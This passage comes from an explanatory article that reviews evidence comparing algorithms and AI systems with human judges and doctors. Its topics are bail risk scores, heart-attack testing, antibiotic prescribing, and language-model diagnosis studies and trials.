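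Defenders of COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and White defendants. Both sides could be right. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those labeled high risk reoffend and 20% of those labeled low risk do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| Labeled high risk, among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
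| Labeled low risk, among those who reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A given risk label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but the groups' error rates differ greatly. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be calibrated for both and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. People therefore have to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Neither calibration nor error rates can show whether the arrests themselves were biased.

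### Lay people against simple tools

Research on COMPAS has also challenged the idea that risk tools predict better than people do. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. The descriptions covered only sex, age, the current charge and the number of earlier adult and juvenile offenses. The participants, who mostly had no expertise in criminal justice, predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

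Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. After each prediction, Dressel and Farid had told participants whether they were right. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and randomly chose who would get this feedback. They also added cases in which the bad outcome was less common. The share of correct predictions for the Broward County defendants was as follows:

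| Who predicts | Any rearrest (48% of cases) | Violent rearrest (11% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

The original result held up, and feedback made little difference when about half of the defendants were rearrested. It mattered a great deal for violent rearrest. People without feedback predicted far too many violent rearrests, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare these were. Seeing one defendant after another turn out not to be rearrested for violence taught them to lower their estimates. (The figures for people with feedback come from their last ten predictions, after they had had time to learn.)

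A rule that predicted no violent rearrests at all would also be right about 89% of the time, so Lin and colleagues also looked at how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. With only the five basic facts, people without feedback ranked them about as well as the statistical models did. The models did better than people when the descriptions included ten more facts, such as employment and drug use. In one set of cases from a southwestern state, the half of defendants whom people rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50% for random choice. The figure was 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for a logistic regression. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but made little difference to the people's.

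These experiments didn't test judges, who have training and see the defendant, and the outcome was reoffending over two years rather than court attendance. They do show that people can match a simple tool when a few facts carry most of the useful information and they learn the right answer immediately. Bail judges rarely work under those conditions. They may hear months later that someone missed court, if at all, and they never find out whether a person they jailed would have come back.

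### Which judges make mistakes, and whether to replace them

Later work has supported the 2018 study's claim that some judges misjudge risk, but it has weakened the case for letting an algorithm make every decision. The most important evidence comes from Rambachan, who reanalyzed the New York data under weaker assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, an approach that works best if judges have similar preferences and similarly useful private information. Rambachan instead tested each judge separately, looking for choices that no private information could justify.

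In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan sorts defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, then compares people the judge released from the riskier five groups with people the judge jailed from the safer five. A judge fails the test if the released people missed court more often than the upper bound on how often the jailed people would have missed it if released. With 25 judges, about one might fail by chance, so Rambachan corrects for the number of tests.

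| Facts allowed to affect the judge's preferences | Judges who fail, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Race | 6 |
| Race and age | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 |

The published estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes corresponds to the 5 judges in the third row. It is a minimum because the test can miss some judges' mistakes. The estimate covers only the 25 judges with the most cases, out of 265 in the data, and the others may be better or worse.

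For every judge who failed, the largest error involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, and most of these errors concerned Black defendants. These judges acted as if the difference between the riskiest and safest defendants were smaller than it was. This fits the earlier finding that judges released about half of the riskiest 1%.

Rambachan then estimates what would happen if an algorithm replaced these judges. The result depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come back, compared with releasing someone who misses court. If the algorithm decides only the riskiest fifth and the safest fifth of cases, it does at least as well as the judges however the two errors are weighted, and up to 20% better for some weightings. If it decides every case, it does no better than the judges, or does worse, when an unnecessary detention is considered 0.3 to 0.8 times as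 bad as a missed court date. For some weightings, full replacement makes the overall result up to 25% worse. Replacing judges who passed the test can also make results worse.

One possible reason is that judges know something useful about people in the middle of the risk range. Another is that Rambachan compares the worst results consistent with the data, whereas the headline gains in the 2018 study rely on imputing missing outcomes. An algorithm with a poorer worst case could still do better in practice. But a court that wanted to be sure of an improvement would have better grounds for using the algorithm only at the extremes of the risk range than for using it everywhere.

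Newer evidence suggests that judges sometimes depart from a model for good reason. Kleinberg and colleagues had attributed such departures largely to noise, because a model of the judges' usual choices did better than the judges. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers read the explanations that judges in Harris County, Texas, gave for some decisions that didn't fit the model. Some mismatches came from errors on forms or from crimes in other counties that the data left out. In others, the judge had learned something at the hearing. One judge granted a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody elsewhere, which the court data didn't show. In some assault cases, charges that looked alike in the data involved very different levels of violence. These examples show that a departure from the model isn't always noise, but they don't show that the extra facts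 made the judges' predictions more accurate.

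## Medical tests and prescriptions: what the comparison with doctors found

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019, published in a journal in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied how well emergency doctors choose whom to test for a heart attack. For patients sent home without a test, they used later heart attacks and deaths to partly substitute for the missing result. They concluded that doctors test many patients who don't need it and miss many who do.

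### Tests that found nothing

The data cover 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked US teaching hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as metastatic cancer or dementia, because doctors might reasonably spare them an invasive procedure. They kept patients whose complaints seemed unrelated to the heart, since a few people with blockages come in with a nosebleed or a sore foot.

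Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent (a small metal tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, and 14.6% of tests were positive.

Their model combined boosted trees with LASSO, a form of regression that discards most of the available variables. It used 16,405 facts about each patient, including diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results from the previous two years and the main symptom noted on arrival. It didn't use anything doctors learned later in the visit, such as the tracing of the heart's electrical activity (the ECG). The researchers trained it on three-quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest. They then divided the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk:

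| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all patients at this risk whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% |
| Second fifth | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% |
| Third fifth | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% |

Although testing cost about $90,000 per year of life gained on average, well within the $150,000 that health economists often treat as acceptable, 62% of the tests had a predicted cost above that limit. The evidence for this overtesting is strong because doctors tested these people and the results are on file. The dollar figures are less certain because they assume that treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter. But even under the most favorable assumptions Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered, tests in the lowest fifth cost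 over $1 million per year of life gained.

### High-risk patients who went home untested

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest risk range. That doesn't show they were wrong about the others, because they could examine patients and so had information that wasn't in the model. In the data held out to evaluate the model, doctors' tests found 266 blockages. If the model's scores were right, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have found another 2,738, a number Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible. When they added ECGs to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had them, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. Filling in the missing test results from similar tested patients would therefore have made the doctors look much worse than they were.

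Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and blockages or heart damage that doctors diagnosed late and a blood test confirmed. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, too low to justify testing everyone. But it was 15.6% among those whose scores fell in the range of the riskiest tenth of tested patients, and 6.8% among those in the range of the next tenth. These two groups made up only 0.9% of the untested patients.

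The patients' ages suggest that doctors were not knowingly leaving high-risk patients untested because they thought them too frail for treatment. The untested patients whom the researchers flagged were 58.5 years old on average, close to the 57.8 average for tested patients, while patients with a recorded reason to avoid invasive treatment averaged 68.5.

ECG use better indicates whether doctors suspected a blockage. An ECG is cheap and harmless, and it helps doctors choose drugs and monitoring even for someone who can't have a stent, so a doctor who suspects a blockage will order one. In the riskiest quarter, 19.1% of patients had neither a heart test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these apparently unsuspected patients had a serious event within 30 days. That is lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients in the same risk range, so the doctors had some useful private information. But the 4.3%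 rate is still more than twice the clinical threshold.

### Busy and quiet shifts for testing

Front-desk staff in an emergency room can influence who gets a heart test, for instance by telling the doctor that a patient is sweating, so testing rates vary between shifts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared 3,951 shifts, adjusting for the hour, weekday and season. Patients were not randomly assigned to shifts, but those on high-testing and low-testing shifts had similar ages, incomes and risk factors, and their predicted risk differed only slightly.

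On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts were no less likely to die within a year. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, mortality was about 2.6 percentage points, or about a third, lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The standard error of the key estimate is nearly half as large as the estimate. In another of the paper's calculations, doctors tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts and 32.3% on the highest-testing quarter. If the mortality figure applies to a gap of that size, about ten extra tests prevented one death, which seems too large a benefit for a treatment that supposedly reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter. The lowest-risk patients may also have done slightly worse on high-testing shifts, based on the estimates.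 Unnecessary procedures may have harmed them, or the shifts may have differed in some other way that affected health. The comparison also can't show whether testing would help patients whom doctors wouldn't test on any shift.

### Why payment for tests can't explain both errors

Hospitals and doctors often earn money from tests, which is the usual explanation for overtesting. Suppose a test costs 5 units and finding a blockage is worth 100. A test is worthwhile if the chance of a blockage is above 5%. A doctor who gains 3 units from each test will order one whenever the chance is above 2%, and will waste tests on patients whose chance is between 2% and 5%. But this doctor will still test every patient with a 20% chance. Pressure to save money might instead raise the doctor's cutoff to 10%, so that patients with a 7% chance go untested, but it would give the doctor no reason to test someone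 with a 1% chance.

A doctor who tests patients with a 1% risk and sends home patients with a 20% risk must be misjudging that risk, unless the doctor has some other reason to treat them differently. Chest pain seems to be part of the problem, because doctors test patients who report chest pain more often than their risk justifies. Incentives are an unlikely explanation. They could produce both errors across a hospital by pushing some doctors to test too much and others too little, but even on the quarter of shifts with the least testing, doctors tested a few of the lowest-risk patients and left about 94% of the highest-risk ones untested.

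A payment scheme that discourages testing won't necessarily eliminate the wasteful tests. Doctors on the lowest-testing shifts tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients than doctors on the highest-testing shifts, but also 82% fewer of the highest-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that a better allocation would reduce the number of tests by 47% and give 29% of the remaining tests to patients whom doctors don't currently test.

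They found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people. About 53% of tests went to patients whose risk was too low to justify testing. The tests that doctors missed equaled at least 18% of the number they carried out. The 18% figure is weaker than the hospital evidence because insurance claims don't include ECG or blood test results, or record whether a doctor suspected a blockage.

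### Antibiotics before the laboratory result

Danish general practitioners who suspect a urinary tract infection wait an average of 3.1 days for the laboratory's result. Ribers and Ullrich (2023), in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, studied 36,972 first consultations at 175 clinics in which the doctor sent a sample. The laboratory analyzed every sample whether or not the doctor had prescribed an antibiotic, so the prescribing decision doesn't create a selective labels problem. The decision to test still could, because doctors chose whose urine to send.

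Doctors prescribed an antibiotic immediately in 39% of these consultations, and the laboratory found bacteria in 38%. Although these totals are close, the patients who received prescriptions were often not the ones with infections. On average, clinics gave an immediate prescription to 60% of infected patients and 26% of uninfected ones.

Some of these mismatches may reflect a reasonable trade-off between treating infections early and limiting antibiotic resistance. If p is the chance of infection, B is the benefit of treating an infected patient now and C is the cost of a prescription to society, the expected benefit is p × B. The doctor should therefore prescribe if

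p > C / B

Ribers and Ullrich estimate that the average doctor acts as if C / B, the harm from a prescription divided by the benefit of curing an infection now, is 0.43. Such a doctor should prescribe immediately when the chance of infection is above 43%, so a patient with a 50% chance should get a prescription and a patient with a 30% chance should wait for the test result. A doctor who puts the ratio at 0.60 would make both patients wait. This doctor may be just as good at diagnosis but care more about resistance.

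### Separating skill from views of cost

It is possible to tell the two apart by looking at infected and uninfected patients separately. Suppose three doctors each see 100 of both:

| Doctor | Infected patients treated | Uninfected patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 26 |
| B | 75 | 41 |
| C | 75 | 26 |

C is better at diagnosis than A, because C treats 15 more infected patients without treating any more uninfected ones. B treats more of both than A does, which could mean that B has the same skill as A but a lower cutoff for treatment.

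Real clinics have different mixes of patients, so Ribers and Ullrich first used a boosted-tree model to estimate how risky each clinic's patients were. They then looked for the combination of skill and cutoff that best fit the clinic's decisions. They distinguished skill at using background facts, such as age and past infections, from skill at examining patients. A doctor with the first skill prescribes more often as the background risk rises, while a doctor with the second prescribes more often to infected patients than to uninfected ones with the same background risk. Clinics generally relied more on the examination, and about a fifth of them seemed to make little use of background facts. These estimates assume that doctors know how risky their patients are overall and follow the rule above. A clinic whose patients were unusually hard to diagnose could also look less skilled than it was.

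Ribers and Ullrich then simulated four policies:

| Policy | All immediate prescriptions | Infected patients treated | Uninfected patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides | −8.9% | No change | −22.7% |
| Doctors receive the model's predictions | +3.5% | +8.3% | −3.9% |
| Doctors receive predictions and give more weight to resistance | −8.1% | No change | −20.6% |
| Doctors only give more weight to resistance | −8.1% | −5.7% | −11.8% |

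In the second row, better information would improve treatment but, surprisingly, slightly increase antibiotic use, because doctors would discover more infections they consider worth treating. The algorithm in the first row reduces prescriptions partly by imposing a stricter cutoff than most doctors would choose. It also uses the doctor's own decision as an input, so that row doesn't compare the algorithm alone with the doctor. The second and third rows assume that doctors combine the predictions perfectly with what they already know, which real doctors may not do.

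### When doctors know more than the model

*Machine learning and physician prescribing*, a companion paper by Ribers and Ullrich, tested a simpler way to divide decisions between the algorithm and doctors, using 48,406 consultations. Patients with a predicted risk of 32% or less would wait for the laboratory result, those at about 60% or more would get an antibiotic immediately, and doctors would decide the rest, about 53% of cases. In simulation, this reduced antibiotic use by 8.1% and prescriptions to uninfected patients by 20.3%, while treating the same number of infected patients. If the algorithm made every decision, it would need 7.1% more prescriptions than the doctors to treat as many infected patients.

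Doctors had the greatest advantage over the model with middle-risk patients, whose past records are least useful for predicting infection. Doctors can ask about the pain and dip a chemical test strip in the urine. They used these strips most often for middle-risk patients, and they treated 65% of infected patients when they used one, compared with 48% when they didn't. False positives from the strips can also lead to unnecessary prescriptions.

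The doctors did much worse with patients at the extremes of risk. Only 27 of the 100 lowest-risk patients they treated had an infection, while 81 of the 100 highest-risk patients they left untreated had one. This resembles Rambachan's finding that an algorithm is safest to use for the riskiest and least risky bail cases.

No doctor in either Danish study saw a prediction, and nobody randomized patients, so the reductions are estimates of what would happen if doctors complied. These estimates may not apply to consultations where the doctor didn't send a sample. The cutoffs also went out of date quickly. When Ribers and Ullrich chose them from 2011 data and applied them throughout 2012, antibiotic use fell by much less, although updating them every six months solved the problem.

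### Randomized trials in US hospitals

The evidence is better for a related decision, how strong an antibiotic to give a hospital patient before doctors know which bacteria are involved. Extended-spectrum antibiotics work against some bacteria that resist the standard drugs, but most patients don't need them. INSPIRE, a set of four trials in hospitals belonging to the US chain HCA Healthcare, tested whether individual risk estimates could reduce the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics.

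*Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. When a doctor orders an extended-spectrum drug in the first three days of a hospital stay, the software estimates the patient's risk of an infection that would require it. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard drug, but the doctor can override the recommendation for any reason. The estimates come from decision trees, with a separate one for each type of infection and resistant organism. The researchers built the trees from the records of 927,008 patients, using information including recent antibiotics, past resistant infections and how often each hospital saw the organism.

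The researchers randomized hospitals rather than patients. Some hospitals received the prompts, along with education for doctors and feedback on their prescribing, while the others continued their usual efforts to limit antibiotic use. With this design, doctors could not carry what they learned from the prompts into their treatment of patients in the comparison group.

The main measure was days of extended-spectrum treatment in the first three days of a stay, with two drugs on one day counting as two. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports that the prompts and accompanying measures reduced it by 28.4% compared with usual practice, among 96,451 patients in 59 hospitals. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports a 17.4% reduction among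 127,403 patients in the same hospitals. The largest reduction was 35%, for abdominal infections in 92 hospitals, as reported in *INSPIRE Trial* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025). The fourth trial, on skin infections, also found a significant reduction, according to *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (NIH Collaboratory, 2025).

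Patients in hospitals with prompts didn't stay significantly longer or need intensive care significantly sooner. In the pneumonia trial, doctors took somewhat longer to move patients to stronger drugs, but they did so for a similar share of patients. The 2026 analysis looked at 36,861 cancer patients from the four trials. Doctors might be reluctant to follow the prompts for these patients because their immunity is weakened. Extended-spectrum treatment still fell by 17% to 27%, again with no sign of harm in length of stay or intensive care transfers. The researchers identified these patients afterwards from diagnosis codes, so this evidence is weaker than the main trial results.

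Lee, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Significant Publications on Infectious Diseases Pharmacotherapy in 2024* that the effect of the prompts is hard to separate from that of the education and feedback. The trials also didn't test whether the decision trees predict resistant infections better than doctors do, but they did show that a risk estimate with a clear recommendation, as part of a wider program, can change prescribing on a large scale without obvious short-term harm. INSPIRE's prompts appeared only when the risk was low and always recommended the narrower drug. That may be why they reduced antibiotic use, while the simulated Danish doctors, who received a prediction for every patient and no recommendation, prescribed slightly more.

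### Learning when to start a drug

In septic shock, an infection causes a patient's blood pressure to fall dangerously low. Doctors normally start with the drug norepinephrine, then have to decide every hour whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. As with bail, a risk score alone isn't enough to make this decision, because it doesn't estimate how adding the drug would change the patient's outcome.

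*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the sequence of actions with the best long-run results. The program learned from hospital records which choices tended to precede better outcomes in patients in a similar condition. Its rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and would usually have started it earlier and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment happened to match the rule were less likely to die.

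Kalimouttou and colleagues didn't randomize patients, so this result is much less certain than INSPIRE's. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also be quicker to give fluids and antibiotics, or may work in better-staffed units. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences only if they are in the records. The rule also differs from normal practice for more than half of patients, and a trial would have to show that following it saves lives.

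### Records of care are not records of illness

Medical records may lack a diagnosis because the patient couldn't get to a doctor, or contain the wrong one because the doctor missed a disease. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* notes that some medical data reflect the doctor's perception of the patient's condition instead of what the patient experienced. A model trained on such records may predict who receives care instead of who is ill.

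The best-known case involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the algorithm predicted medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm could predict spending quite accurately and still underestimate Black patients' needs. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

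The heart attack study has a similar problem, because it counts a test as positive only if the patient received a stent or surgery. If doctors treat a smaller share of the blockages in one group of patients, the model will underestimate that group's risk, and testing won't reveal the mistake, just as with unequal policing in arrest data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that doctors are more likely to treat too many people than too few, which would make tests look more useful than they are and overtesting harder to detect. That is a reasonable defense of the overall result, but tests would still look less useful than they are for any group that doctors undertreat.

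The evidence on missed heart attacks is less vulnerable because it relies on what happened to patients afterwards. The data on deaths come from Social Security records, which cover people who never returned to the hospital. Other events count only if the patient came back to the same health system, so the true rates are probably higher. But doctors are also more likely to diagnose a heart problem in someone already in the hospital for a test, which could make the measured rates too high, so the comparison of shifts leaves out diagnoses made in the first 30 days.

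The outcome in the Danish studies is more objective because a laboratory test for bacteria requires little human judgment. But some people carry bacteria without needing treatment, so a positive result doesn't always mean the doctor should have prescribed an antibiotic. To check this, Ribers and Ullrich examined 1,820 patients with bacteria whom their rule would have treated immediately but whose doctors had waited. After the test results could have arrived, 71.8% of them got an antibiotic, so the doctors mostly agreed that these patients needed one. The others might have recovered on their own, so the rule might have given them an unnecessary drug. Under the least favorable assumption about these later prescriptions, the rule would reduce antibiotic use by 5.3% instead of 8.1%.

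## Language models against doctors on diagnosis and treatment plans

The models in the bail, heart attack and antibiotic studies each learned from past cases to predict one kind of outcome. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text and can respond to questions on almost any subject. Given a description of a patient, it can suggest what to ask next, which tests to order, what the illness is and how to treat it, so researchers can compare it with doctors on a whole diagnosis instead of a single decision.

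Studies of language models also grade performance differently. Most take a finished case, hide how it ended, and check whether the model's diagnosis matches the one on file, or ask experts to rate its treatment plan. Using finished cases seems to reduce the selective labels problem because every case has an answer, but the problem returns when the model asks for a test that the patient's doctors never ordered, because there is no result to give it. This method also restricts researchers to cases that someone has already solved, and a correct diagnosis doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

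### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes unusually hard cases to teach doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of them into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

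At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a test wasn't in the file. This hinted to players that they were on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had it make up a realistic result instead. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, some from the file and some made up, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, usually because the grade was too low. The estimated cost of a case is $300 per visit plus the price of each test on a US health system's 2023 price list.

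Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks for mistakes. They debate and agree on the next step, but the written debate may not show how the model actually decided.

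DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes a patient who kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve problems and never found the cause. With GPT-5 playing the five doctors, MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with a past gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

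*Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the study on October 22, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors diagnosed 22% of the hard cases correctly without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. DoNews gives the costs:

| Who diagnoses | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
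| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the advantage over doctors came from the underlying model. The panel added only about four percentage points, but it cut the cost by about a third. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that diagnosis cost less with MAI-DxO than with human doctors, but only the version with a budget cost less than doctors who had references.

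The study also included 325 emergency cases that were more typical. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of these correctly, compared with 47% for doctors, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on rare diseases.

### An agent in a simulated hospital record system

A team led by Jakob Kather in Dresden developed MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). It works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can take a history, order tests, interpret the results, prescribe drugs and plan surgery or admission. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA has more than 85,000 options. The team tested it on 574 real emergency cases from a public dataset. A second AI agent played the patient and shared only what was in the record.

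MIRA's diagnosis matched the one in the dataset 88.9% of the time. On 311 of the cases, doctors worked under the same conditions:

| Who diagnoses | Correct |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four experienced specialists | 78.1% |
| Mixed group of residents and specialists | 71.1% |

The gap between MIRA and the specialists amounts to about 30 of the 311 cases. It is much smaller than the gap in the Microsoft study, perhaps because these doctors were specialists and the cases were less obscure.

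The study uses the hospital's recorded diagnosis as the correct answer, so the doctors who treated the patients are right by definition, and the study can't show that MIRA would have done better than they did. MIRA did better than doctors who worked through a simulator and couldn't see or touch the patient. Each case also fit one of eight diagnoses, whereas emergency doctors see many people who have several illnesses at once or vague symptoms that nobody explains.

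MIRA's choice of tests is harder to grade. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) ran a later version, MIRA-v2, on 546 cases with three language models. Depending on the model, it requested between 36% and 44% of the blood tests in the patients' records. Hospitals order many tests that patients don't need, so leaving some out might be a strength. But comparing MIRA-v2's requests with the records can't show whether it skipped tests that would have ruled out something dangerous.

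The evidence on treatment is similarly limited. TU Dresden (2026) describes MIRA's treatment decisions as safe and consistent with guidelines, but no patient received those treatments, so this assessment is based on the plans rather than on patient outcomes.

### Which advantages should survive outside the simulation

The models' broad medical knowledge is the advantage most likely to carry over. Nori and colleagues at first barred doctors from using search engines because the published cases are online. Allowing references closed less than a quarter of the gap between doctors and MAI-DxO. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* reports that on the harder questions in a test of drug knowledge, Google's medical system AMIE scored 58%, compared with 48% for primary care doctors who could look things up.

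Besides looking things up, doctors can refer patients to specialists, as a general practitioner does when they suspect a rare cancer. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version of the Microsoft study were all generalists, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues ask whether it would be fairer to compare such a system with a whole hospital team. The study didn't include that comparison, so its results are more relevant to a clinic with no specialists nearby than to a large hospital.

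The selection of cases is a more serious problem. None of the journal's patients were healthy or had a minor complaint that would go away by itself, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 patients at an ordinary clinic have a rare disease. A system that detects 80% of these cases finds 16. If it also wrongly suspects a rare disease in 5% of the other 9,980, it raises 499 false alarms, about 31 for each correct diagnosis, but it would still score 80% on the journal's cases. The 325 emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they come from a database of hospital admissions, so they probably leave out many patients whom doctors would send home.

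Simulations also make it too easy to get information. In one of the journal's cases, a man in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A language model working alone focused on a possible reaction to antibiotics and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. One of MAI-DxO's questions was whether he had swallowed any sanitizer. The gatekeeper confirmed that he had, because it was in the file, and MAI-DxO solved the case for $795. A real patient might deny drinking it, or be too confused to answer.

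In both studies, someone had already examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and written them down. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, but it too worked from prepared patient profiles and histories. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the real test is how models handle unstructured and incomplete information, and that human clinicians still handle it better.

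### A randomized trial in Kenya

The largest test of whether such advice helps real patients took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert if it detects a possible mistake. Clinicians decide whether to act on the alert, and patients never see it. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o during the trial, according to Michigan Public (2026).

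An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study measured the quality of the clinicians' decisions, not their patients' health.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, measured patients' health directly. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the AI tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

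| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients with a known result | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The 23% figure is weak evidence of a benefit because even its direction depends on the adjustment. The researchers found no sign that the tool was unsafe and concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

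The tool seemed to improve clinicians' work. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used it found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans in the group that had. ReachMD reports that antibiotic-related costs were also lower.

The better decisions may have had no clear effect on health partly because few treatments failed in either group. If the tool reduced failures by a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial would need roughly 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomized clinicians rather than patients. The trial also measured treatment failure over only two weeks. Michigan Public describes a child whom a clinician named Njeri would have sent home if the tool hadn't alerted her. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Catching such a condition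 early could matter a great deal without preventing a treatment failure within two weeks.

Harmful advice may also have offset some of the tool's benefit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 visits to Penda's clinics from July to September 2024, before the trial. The tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, the clinicians' first notes contained a risk to the patient that the final notes did not. The tool may have improved before the trial began, but its net benefit was probably smaller than the number of mistakes it caught would imply.

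GPT-4o is much weaker than the models in the 2026 simulations, so the Kenyan result doesn't show that newer models wouldn't help. But even GPT-4o diagnosed 49% of the journal's hard cases in the 2025 version of the Microsoft study, while doctors diagnosed 20%. A large lead over doctors on hard simulated cases is therefore poor evidence that a model will improve the health of ordinary clinic patients, most of whom recover anyway.

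### First conversations with patients

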